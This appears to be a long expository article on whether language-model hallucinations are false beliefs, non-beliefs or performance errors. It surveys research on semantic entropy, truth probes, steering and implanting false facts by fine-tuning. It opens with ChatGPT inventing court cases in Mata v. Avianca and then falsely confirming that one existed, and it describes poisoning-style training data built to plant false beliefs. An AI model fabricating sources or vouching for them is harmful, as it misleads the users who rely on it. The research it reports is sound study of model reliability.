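In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, the plaintiff's lawyer Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT for court decisions that supported the claim, with requests such as "show me more cases". ChatGPT supplied several that did not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". Schwartz later asked whether Varghese was a real case. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) reports that ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was available in two legal databases. Schwartz also asked about "the other cases you provided", which suggests that he was still in the conversation where ChatGPT had invented them.

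ChatGPT's confirmation of the Varghese case is weak evidence that it believed the case existed. The conversation already contained the case's name, a citation and a summary, so ChatGPT could confirm the case just by continuing the text. At most, the false belief would belong to the agent in that conversation.

Questions about the content of the case would have revealed more. The decision ChatGPT generated begins with a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then describes the claims of a passenger named Anish Varghese, whom the airline had kept off an overbooked flight. ChatGPT maintained that the case existed but gave no consistent account of what it was about, so even the conversation-level belief had little content.

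In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) measured how often models reject their own false claims in a new session. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions too hard for a model to answer in a single step. One third of the questions asked whether a number was prime, one third whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the rest whether a list of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not prime and added that 13 × 745 = 9,677, which is false.

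The researchers then took the false claims out of the explanations and asked the same model about them separately. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. For example, GPT-4 had named John P. Hale as a senator who attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked separately where Hale studied, it answered Bowdoin. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because an early mistake leads the model to make more mistakes consistent with it.

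The claims that the models rejected should not be classified as false beliefs, because the models made them to support an answer they had already given and rejected them when that answer was no longer in the conversation. The claims that they did not reject are better candidates, but each needs to be tested with more than one question, since a model may tend to say yes.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made them far more accurate, but when GPT-4 still got an answer wrong, its reasoning contained a snowballed claim about 95% of the time. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found a related pattern in long answers from newer models, the Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A claim was more likely to be unsupported when it followed an unsupported claim than when it followed a supported one, and the ratio rose with model size, from 1.28 to 2.85. Part of this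 was because some topics are harder than others. Among answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, the ratio rose from 1.08 to 1.71. So if a model makes ten false statements in one biography, an assessor should not count them as ten independent signs of what it believes.

### Measuring how much the answers agree

Counting identical answers is a poor way to measure steadiness, because a model can express the same claim in many ways. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solve this by grouping answers by meaning. They sample several answers to a question and use a language model to compare them. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. The semantic entropy of the answers is then:

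SE = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. This is the simpler of their two versions and needs only the text of the answers. The other also uses the probabilities the model assigned to them.

Imagine that an assessor asks a model for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation in ten fresh conversations. Six answers give the boosting title in slightly different words, two give a title about game theory, one gives a title about privacy and one gives a title about clustering. The shares are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so:

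SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.32 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 1.09

| Ten answers, grouped by meaning | Semantic entropy | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | A steady answer, and a candidate for false belief if it is wrong |
| 6, 2, 1, 1 | 1.09 | A leaning towards one answer |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.30 | No preferred answer |

The assessor has to sample the answers at random, because if the software always takes the most probable token, even a wild guess will be the same in all ten conversations and the entropy will be zero. The grouping also requires judgement. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, their method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, which made the model look more uncertain than it was.

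They tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording. They conclude that a large share of the errors were confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answers KRAS G12D.

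High entropy is evidence against the model believing any one of the answers. A more recent paper, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, takes incompatible answers to indicate "the absence of a stable underlying semantic belief". That conclusion may be too hasty in the sotorasib example, where one of the competing answers was correct. An answer with low entropy can still be false. Farquhar and colleagues set aside models that are consistently wrong because they learned an error from their training data. Their method can't detect those errors, which should be the ones of most interest to an assessor looking for false beliefs.

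### Popular misconceptions

Agrawal and colleagues give the common claim that humans use only 10% of their brains as an example of an error grounded in the training data, as opposed to one the model made up. A model that learned a false claim this way is likely to repeat it when the question is reworded, because the claim appeared in many different forms in the training data.

The best-known test of such errors is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. It has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception or superstition, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. In their experiments, larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones. This makes more sense if the larger models had become better at reproducing what people commonly say than if the errors came from a simple lack of information, since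 larger models usually know more.

This is good evidence that models learn falsehoods from text, but a model that learns a misconception was probably also trained on corrections of it. It may repeat the misconception in a casual conversation and reject it in a medical one, so the assessor has to vary the setting as well as the wording. Because the TruthfulQA questions are now well known, less famous misconceptions would be a fairer test of a current model.

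### Facts that researchers implant

When a model repeats a common misconception, nobody outside the developer knows exactly what text it was trained on. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model on a falsehood they invented. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) generated about 40,000 documents for each false claim, including news articles and textbook passages that treated it as true. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and used the mix to train a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. One claim was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

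They compared this with stating the false claim in the model's instructions and with mechanistic editing, which changes selected weights directly. The 24 false claims ranged from plausible news, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries, to the blatantly false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. A second language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

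The researchers tested generality by giving the models tasks that depended on the false claim without mentioning it. For the cake claim, these included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, since hotter ovens wear out sooner. Models trained on the documents generally used the false claim in their work, and so did models that had only read it in their instructions. The most blatant falsehoods were an exception in practical tasks. Mechanistic editing worked poorly throughout.

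To challenge the false claim, the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, argue against the claim for four turns. Models that had the claim only in their instructions often abandoned it, while models trained on the documents mostly kept it. Some of the trained models tried to persuade Claude with supporting details from the documents. In a separate test on a reasoning model, longer reasoning made little difference.

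**Internal representation.** Slocum and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted claims. The probes mostly classed the implanted claims as true and the real facts as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. In a harder test on a smaller model, the researchers trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event from after the model's original training. Catching a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieved it. The researchers suspect that the probes picked up on a quirk of the generated documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

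For the plausible claims, this is the best evidence so far that a language model can have a false belief. The same falsehood affected the model's answers and its work, persisted when the model was challenged, and resembled real knowledge inside the network. An interpretationist and a representationalist could both accept this evidence, but someone who thinks belief requires consciousness would not.

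The belief was much less convincing when the claim contradicted basic science. A model trained on the false inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text that stated it. The model had learned to use the claim without rejecting what it already knew, so whether it "believed" the law depended on the task.

Claims in a model's instructions are a useful comparison for the Varghese case, where the false claim was also in the conversation. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tried to strengthen such claims by training models to take facts from a marked part of the prompt. This worked better than ordinary instructions, but the models still abandoned the claim under repeated challenge more than models with the claim trained into their weights. A falsehood that exists only in the conversation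 tends to be less stable than one in the weights, even when the model repeats it confidently.

None of this shows that ordinary hallucinations are false beliefs. Slocum and colleagues used tens of thousands of documents to implant each claim, whereas a typical invented reference has no documents supporting it. Their results are most relevant to falsehoods common in the training data, such as popular misconceptions and perhaps the wrong AugMix title.

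### A steady habit of speech

A model can also give a steady answer out of something like a verbal habit, as when it completes "twinkle, twinkle" with "little". It might reliably say "We use only 10% of our brains" because that stock phrase so often follows questions about the brain. Repeating the question will not distinguish the habit from a belief, because both would produce the same answer. Rewording the question helps only a little if the new wording still prompts the phrase.

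Questions about consequences are a better test. If most of the brain were unused, most small brain injuries would do no harm. An assessor could start a fresh conversation and, without mentioning the myth, ask how likely an injury at a random place in the brain is to cause problems. A model that believed the myth should say this is unlikely. If the model explains that damage almost anywhere can cause problems, yet still gives the 10% figure whenever asked for it, the figure is more likely to be a habit of speech.

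Even this test is not conclusive, because people often fail to draw the consequences of what they believe. Many people who repeat the 10% figure would be alarmed by a small brain injury, and we don't usually conclude that they never believed the figure. Demanding perfect consistency from a model holds it to a stricter standard than we apply to each other. A fairer test is whether the false claim affects the model's other answers about as much as a true claim of similar importance does.

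## Checking whether the model had the right answer

GPT-4o gave a wrong title for Adam Kalai's dissertation, but the correct one may still be in its weights. Before classifying the answer as a performance error, an assessor has to show that the model has the correct title stored and can normally produce it, and that an identifiable factor prevented it from doing so this time.

If the weights don't contain the correct title, the model had no right answer to express. If they contain it but the model can never produce it, the failure is hardly a performance error, because a performance error is an exception to what the model usually does. Unless we can identify what interfered, we could excuse any wrong answer as a performance error.

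### What counts as getting in the way

Psychologists have long had to tell whether a subject lacks an ability or is only prevented from showing it. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives two examples. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. They stare longer at objects that seem to float than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expect unsupported objects to fall. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuited to it, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words but never the grammar, which made it safer to conclude that the ability itself was missing.

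In both cases, the researchers removed a suspected obstacle and checked whether the ability appeared. Firestone applies this method mainly to image recognition, but it suits stored facts too. An assessor can change the prompt's wording or format, or give the model more time to reason, without supplying the answer. If the correct title never appears, the assessor has some reason to think the model lacks it, though nobody has a complete list of the obstacles a language model can face. *Agentic Large Language Models* mentions prompt format, how the software splits text into tokens, text length and output limits.

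Millière and Rathkopf count something as an obstacle, rather than part of the missing ability, if it makes performance worse and is independent of the ability being tested. A five-word limit on the answer would meet both conditions, because it would prevent a model from giving Kalai's seven-word title and is unrelated to whether the model has the title.

Other cases are disputed. Language models do well at puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?", but worse when the puzzle uses a shuffled alphabet. Some researchers concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Others replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly unless they can run code. Whether counting is an obstacle to reasoning by analogy or part of it depends on how broadly one defines such reasoning.

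Attributing the wrong title to interference is also disputable. Millière and Rathkopf say that the cause of a performance error should lie outside the parts of the system that explain its successes, but associations between people and topics probably help the model give many correct titles. The case for a performance error is therefore weaker here than when a word limit causes the failure, even if the model has the right title stored.

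### Sorting errors by knowledge and certainty

Simhi and colleagues developed a procedure for drawing this distinction and applied it to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They first tested what each model knew, using two large sets of trivia questions. For each question they collected six answers, one generated by always taking the most probable token and five by sampling. The prompt included three other questions with their answers to show the format.

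A model counted as knowing the answer if all six of its answers matched the reference answer, and as lacking it if none did. Questions with mixed results, under 6% of the total, were set aside. The models knew about two thirds of the answers in the easier set and about a third in the harder one.

The researchers then asked the known questions again with different introductions. Some told the model to be accurate, some imitated ordinary requests for help, and some imitated a hesitant user. Another, with deliberate typing errors, described a student called Bob who only needed to just pass a test. The models got between 3.7% and 13.9% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the introduction. Llama, for example, had given the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but answered "Arctic fox" after being told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

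These errors come close to meeting all three conditions. The model has the answer and normally gives it, and the error appeared when the prompt changed. It is less clear which change caused the error, because the later prompts had a new introduction and also only one example question, where the knowledge test had three.

**The steering check.** Simhi and colleagues wanted independent evidence that their two groups of errors differed. They used steering, which means changing a model's internal activations while it produces an answer. The change was:

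new state = old state + α × (average state for correct answers − average state for wrong answers)

The number α sets the steering strength. The averages come from other questions, so steering does not supply the answer to this one. It should therefore help mainly when the answer is already in the weights. Steering corrected up to 22% of the errors the models made despite knowledge, and under 8% of the errors they made without it.

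The difference supports the sorting as a whole, but it can't confirm the label on any one error. Steering failed to correct roughly four fifths or more of the errors even where the knowledge was present. It also corrected a few errors where the knowledge was supposedly absent, though some of those models may have had knowledge that didn't show up in the six answers.

The researchers also measured how certain the models were, using the probability of the first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. Combining knowledge with certainty gives four categories, and the last column of the table adds the classification that each one most naturally suggests.

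| Category | Model has the right answer | Model is certain of its wrong answer | Classification it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty misalignment | Yes | Yes | Performance error, unless the wrong answer is also a settled one |
| Hesitation | Yes | No | Performance error |
| Uninformed guess | No | Yes | False belief if the model learned the error from text; otherwise non-belief |
| Informed hedging | No | No | Non-belief |

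Between 9% and 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the right answer were confident errors. For example, if a model knows the answers to 100 questions but gets ten wrong when the questions are given a new introduction, about one to four of those ten would be confident errors.

Simhi and colleagues caused these errors on purpose to study them, so the rates may not carry over to everyday use. They also compared answers by exact match, which sometimes marks a correct answer as wrong. They checked 40 of the supposed errors by hand and found one such case.

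### When a confident error comes back

An earlier paper, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, is more explicit about which errors belong in the confident group. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) want to exclude cases in which a model is certain of a wrong answer because it believes that answer is true. They use the knowledge test to do this, reasoning that if the model reliably gives the right answer to the plain question, it does not really believe the wrong one.

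Their next finding is one reason to doubt that reasoning. They used two introductions, the story about Bob and one in the voice of a child with a school project, and compared which questions led to confident errors under each. For Llama on the easier questions, using first-token probability, the two groups of confident errors overlapped by 27%, while randomly chosen groups of the same size overlapped by under 4%. The pattern was similar for other models. Confident errors were at least as common in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model as in the 9-billion-parameter one.

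Lapses caused by distraction should affect different questions each time. An error that recurs on the same questions, with high certainty, looks more like something the model has learned. Llama might have one association that leads to the polar bear and another that leads to the Arctic fox, and the prompt might determine which one it uses. An interpretationist could say that the model believes one thing in one setting and the opposite in another. The overlap figures show only that the model got the same questions wrong, so an assessor should also check whether it gave the same wrong answer, and whether that answer affects its answers to related questions.

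### Right answers that a model never gives

The six-answer test counts a model as ignorant if it never produces the right answer. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for knowledge that such a test would miss. They define a model's knowledge of an answer by how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer

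External scores rank the model's answers using only the probabilities that the model assigns to text. The internal score comes from a probe that the researchers trained on other questions to tell correct answers from wrong ones. If the internal score ranks answers better than every external score, the researchers say that the model has hidden knowledge.

In one example, researchers asked Gemma which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

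| Answer | Correct | Probability that Gemma generates it | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. K is the fraction of these pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. When answers are scored by the probability of generating them, the correct answer scores higher in only three pairs, so K = 3/8. With the internal score, it scores higher in all eight, so K = 1.

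The researchers ran this test on about 1,700 questions and three models, sampling 1,000 answers to each question. K was on average 40% higher with the internal score than with the best external one, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the internal score ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never generated it in 1,000 attempts.

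These results make it harder to infer ignorance from repeated failure, but they are weaker evidence of a performance error than the word "knowledge" suggests. A correct answer can score higher than every wrong answer it is paired with and still get a low score. The internal score is the probe's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, and it was below one half for all six answers about the bus. On that reading, the probe rated even "Volvo Buses" as more likely wrong than right, though it scored higher than the other five.

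An answer that never appears in 1,000 attempts also fails the condition that the model can normally produce it. Asking the model to judge a proposed answer often works better than having it generate one, but in this example Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same high rating. The most cautious description is that Gemma has information favouring the right answer but doesn't use it well.

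### Where the right answer gets lost

A language model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the model's internal state. After the last layer, the model converts this state into a score for every token. If the software always picks the most probable token, it outputs the one with the highest score. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) ask whether a correct answer can be present in the middle layers but not get the highest final score. They distinguish "read", where researchers can decode the first token of the right answer from the middle layers, from "write", where that token gets the highest final score.

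They measure the outcome with a margin:

margin = score of the correct token − score of its strongest rival

The title of Kalai's dissertation begins with "Probabilistic", but GPT-4o's answer begins with "Boosting". Suppose each word is one token and the final scores are 11.2 for "Probabilistic" and 13.0 for "Boosting". The margin is 11.2 − 13.0 = −1.8, so the model begins with "Boosting", which is about six times as probable as "Probabilistic" because e^1.8 ≈ 6.

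Ruscio and Thompson asked each of eight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, 500 questions about people, places and works. They then examined the failures, where the correct answer's first token did not score highest in the model's output. They counted that token as readable if it scored higher in the middle layers than the first tokens of up to eight other answers to the same type of question. For a question about a birthplace, for instance, they compared it with the first tokens of other people's birthplaces. They read the layers using three methods and also ran a control.

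| Reader | How it works | Share of failures with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Applies the model's own final scoring step to the middle layers | 23.2% to 41.8% |
| Tuned reader | Converts the middle state into the form the final step expects, then scores it | 33.3% to 42.5% |
| Trained probe | Learns from other questions to separate correct tokens from the alternatives | 27.2% to 30.8% |
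| Control | Trains the same kind of probe with a randomly chosen token marked as correct | 10.0% to 14.9% |

The trained probe found readable answers at a rate well above the control's in every model, so the method alone does not explain its results. But the readers often disagreed about which failures were readable. Of the failures that the logit lens or the tuned reader marked as readable, both marked only 36% to 59%. All three readers agreed on only 9.8% to 16.0% of failures. An assessor checking whether the model had the answer in a particular case could easily get a different result by switching readers.

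The researchers also changed the final state so that the correct first token received the support it typically gets when the model answers correctly. In the dissertation example, this might raise "Probabilistic" from 11.2 to 13.7. It could also raise "Boosting" a little, say to 13.4, because the model represents the two words in overlapping ways. "Probabilistic" would then lead by 0.3, and the answer would begin correctly.

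This edit corrected the first token in 83% to 92% of failures, while a random change of the same size corrected almost none. The complete answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0% of the same failures, because a model can start correctly with "Probabilistic" and still invent the rest of the title.

The high repair rate does not prove that the models had the answers all along. The researchers had to know the correct token to boost it, so the edit partly supplies the answer. The edit also worked on failures with no readable answer. When Ruscio and Thompson matched readable and unreadable failures with similar margins, failures with answers readable with the logit lens were repaired less often in all eight models, although the difference could have been chance in three of them.

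These figures come from the corrected version of the paper. The original code processed the final state one extra time, which distorted the margins and the effects of the edits. Ruscio and Thompson have withdrawn their earlier conclusion that models divide into two types according to why they fail.

In 67% to 82% of failures, the model's average state already favoured the wrong token over the right one, and this preference was stronger for frequent tokens. Removing the part of the final state associated with frequency repaired only 1.7% to 5.4% of failures. Frequency may contribute to an error such as the boosting title, but an assessor can't assume that it is what prevented the right answer.

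Changing the prompt's format gives much better evidence. Ruscio and Thompson looked for questions that a model answered correctly in one format, such as "Question" and "Answer", but incorrectly in another, such as "Q" and "A". They found 18 to 45 such questions per model among the 500 questions. They then copied the model's internal state partway through the network from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected the first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when they copied the state from a different question.

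These cases meet the conditions for a performance error with little room for dispute, since neither format contains the answer and the format is clearly separate from the fact. They make up 4% to 9% of the questions. The researchers tried only four formats, so there are probably more such cases, but the number is far smaller than one would expect from the readable share.

### One candidate among several

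Being able to decode the right answer from a model does not establish that the model had the right answer. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model ranked the correct answer first for 17.2% of the questions in one set, but among its top five for 57.9%. A model may answer that the capital of Washington state is Seattle while also giving a high probability to Olympia, the correct answer.

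The paper takes this as a sign that the model stores more than it expresses, but it might show only that the model can list cities in Washington. Someone who has narrowed the capital down to Seattle, Olympia, Spokane, Tacoma and Vancouver has some relevant information, but we wouldn't say that they knew it was Olympia and misspoke. Ruscio and Thompson's test is stricter because the correct token has to beat the alternatives. However, it is compared with at most eight of them, and those may not include the answer the model finally gives.

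Ruscio and Thompson deny that an answer readable from a model's middle layers is a belief, because later layers may transform or suppress it. Millière and Rathkopf also warn, more generally, that researchers can sometimes decode features that play no significant part in what a network does. Ruscio and Thompson tested for this by removing the readable signal from the middle layers. The correct token's final margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points, while removing a random signal of the same size had almost no effect. The models therefore seem to use the information, although the researchers still have to recheck which questions the test included.

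If a state in the model favours the right answer and affects the output, a representationalist might count it as a weak belief, or as the beginning of one. But the wrong answer is a performance error only if the model had in some sense settled on the right one, and a signal for the right answer doesn't show this if a signal for another answer outweighs it at the final step.

### Evidence from larger models

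All these experiments used small models, mostly because researchers need access to the internal activations and sampling 1,000 answers per question takes a lot of compute. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) designed a test that needs only the models' answers, and ran it on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. In the title, an empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a fact it stored but can't retrieve.

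One study used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test what models had stored and what they could recall. To test storage, the researchers gave a model the passage leading up to a fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about what came next. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, they might ask where the band Oasis played its first gig and, in the other direction, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted the fact as recallable if the model was right more than half the time on all four.

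GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they couldn't recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning first. With reasoning, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts they had apparently not stored. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model find an answer it already has.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that some of the "hidden" knowledge others have found inside models may just need the right prompt. If so, some answers that seemed unusable would be usable, and performance errors would be more common than the results on small models imply.

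Facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and facts asked about in reverse were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages, nearly as many as from popular pages, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of those it had stored, compared with 84.6% for popular pages. The models answered reversed questions less accurately than forward ones, but did at least as well on them in multiple-choice form, so they had stored the link and could recognise it.

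The storage test is generous, however, because its passages can make the answer easier to guess. They average 116 words and don't contain the answer, and the researchers tried to choose facts that nobody could guess from the context. The recall test is strict, because a model that fails a single reversed question counts as unable to recall the fact. The gap between the two tests therefore overstates how often a model with the right answer would get an ordinary question wrong. Wikipedia is also a favourable source, so a model that has stored nearly all of these facts may have stored far fewer dissertation titles.

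An assessor can still apply the method to Kalai's dissertation by turning off web search, giving the model the start of a catalogue entry with Kalai's name, the university and the year, and asking it several times to fill in the title. The exact title is too specific to produce by luck, so repeated correct answers would show that the model has it stored. Picking the title from four options would be much weaker evidence, because a random guess is right a quarter of the time.

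The assessor would then ask for the title in ordinary questions with different wordings. If most of the answers are right, the boosting title was probably a performance error, and changing one part of the original prompt at a time may reveal the cause. If the correct title appears only in the catalogue entry, the model has the information but can't normally use it, and the assessor should report that instead of calling the wrong answer a performance error.

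## Reading the model's internal signals of truth and confidence

Even if GPT-4o has the right title of Kalai's dissertation stored, we still don't know whether the network internally represented the wrong one, the boosting title, as true, false or doubtful while producing it. If it represented the title as true, that favours a false belief. If it represented the title as false or doubtful, the model probably didn't believe it. The error would then be a performance error if the model can normally give the right title, and a non-belief if it has no right title to give.

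Researchers use truth probes to look for internal signals of truth. A probe requires access to the network's activations, so outsiders can use one on a model with downloadable weights, such as Llama, but only OpenAI could use one on GPT-4o.

### How a truth probe works

To train a probe, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false and that the model probably has enough information to judge. They feed each statement to the model and record its internal state in one layer at the last token, because only there has the model processed the whole statement. They then train a small classifier to predict "true" or "false" from that state, without seeing the words. A common form is:

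probe score = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here h is the internal state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Training sets w and b, and σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a state had two numbers instead of the thousands in a real one, and training gave w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. If "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba" produces the state (1.2, 0.4), the sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5 and the score is 0.82, so the probe classifies the statement as true. If "Rome is the name of a country" produces (0.1, 0.9), the sum is −1.2 and the score is 0.23, so the probe classifies it as false.

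The researchers then test the probe on statements they left out of training, preferably about other subjects. Only a probe that passes is worth applying to a hallucination.

### The early claims

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a model needs some internal record of whether a statement is true, because a statement's truth affects what text is likely to follow. A claim that the sun orbits the Earth, for example, may well be followed by a remark that this is an old misconception. They assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six subjects, trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the sixth. Average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. When they asked a model directly whether the statements were true, it did little better than guessing.

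They also explained why a model might produce a statement that its activations indicate is false. A model commits to each token before it has generated the rest of the sentence. Once GPT-4 had the words "Pluto is the smallest", there were few true ways to continue, and it called Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, although Pluto is the second largest. If this explanation is right, GPT-4 may have written this without believing it.

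Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes without telling them which statements were true. They answered each question both "Yes" and "No" and looked for a signal that treated the two answers as opposites. Training minimises this quantity:

loss = (1 − p₁ − p₂)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probe's scores for the two answers. The first term is small when the scores add up to nearly 1, and the second is small when one of them is near 0. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while scores of 0.5 for both answers give a loss of 0.25.

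These probes were often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This suggested a model could represent a statement as true even when its answer was "false". However, the probes were only 62.1% accurate on GPT-J, the one model in the study with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

Hadas Orgad and colleagues later trained probes on answers that models had generated themselves. They concluded that models encode more information about truth than appears in their answers, but also found that a probe trained on one set of questions often did badly on another.

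### What else a probe might detect

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated both methods on a Llama model with 33 billion parameters. The negation problem described earlier also affected their supervised probes, which were trained on labelled statements. Even when the training data included some negated sentences, the probes were only 53% to 63% accurate on other negated sentences.

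The label-free probes achieved a very low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. Most of them had learned to detect which sentence in each pair contained a negation. This was enough to achieve a low loss because the formula only rewards giving the two sentences opposite scores.

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better training can fully solve the problem. A label-free probe can also detect a related property instead of truth. For example, "true and commonly believed" passes the test of opposites, because the probabilities that a statement has this property and that it lacks it add up to 1.

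Even an accurate probe might misreport the model's view. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who makes excellent stock market forecasts by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. Those forecasts are not the uncle's opinions. A probe could likewise give correct verdicts by reversing a signal that the model itself uses as it is. Similarly, a probe score of 0.82 doesn't mean that the model is 82% confident, because training penalised only the probe for inaccurate scores.

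Later work has fixed some of these faults. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, wanted to stop probes from relying on features such as answer length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each of the models' own answers to trivia questions, and trained probes to detect whether the added word was right. They put "True" after half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, and "False" after the rest, so an answer's length or style could not reveal the label by itself.

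The probes were trained on one set of questions and tested on two others. The AUC was 0.68 to 0.74 on one set and 0.57 to 0.68 on the other. In five of the six comparisons, these probes did better than probes trained in the usual way. This is good evidence that small models have some signal of correctness that carries over between question sets. But the lower scores came from questions about obscure subjects, where hallucinations are common. With an AUC of 0.6, the probe puts a correct and an incorrect case in the wrong order 40% of the time, so its score is very weak evidence about whether any single answer is correct.

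### Misconceptions and the labels problem

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia knows this is wrong. They used the misconceptions in TruthfulQA to compare probes with measures based on the model's output. The table gives the AUC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Model | Asking the model if the answer is true | Semantic entropy | Label-free probe | Supervised probe |
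|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The output-based measures scored between 0.44 and 0.64, and the supervised probes between 0.80 and 0.94. This gap was specific to misconceptions. On three ordinary sets of questions, asking Qwen2 7B whether an answer was true gave an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95, about the same as reading its internal state.

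Cho and colleagues think the output scores are low because the model confidently gives the wrong answer, so its output reflects what it believes and not whether it is correct. If they are right, a misconception can be a genuine false belief even though a probe classifies it as false, because the probe would have learned from the labels when to reverse the model's belief. The probe's result would then not show that the models represent the misconceptions as false and state them anyway.

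Several of their results suggest that much of the probes' performance comes from the labels. Measures that used no labels mostly scored between 0.51 and 0.62. Supervised probes trained only on the misconceptions scored between 0.39 and 0.66 on other question sets, and the GPT-2 probe scored exactly at chance. A probe that had found a general representation of truth should have done better. Training on several question sets together raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the larger models, all of which had been further trained to follow instructions.

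Cho and colleagues also found evidence that the models use the signal. Pushing Qwen2 7B's internal state towards "correct" lowered its error rate on the misconceptions from 56% to 52%, and pushing it the other way raised the rate to 61%. A push in a random direction changed the rate by less than one percentage point. They also ruled out answer length as an explanation, and the probes still worked on reworded answers.

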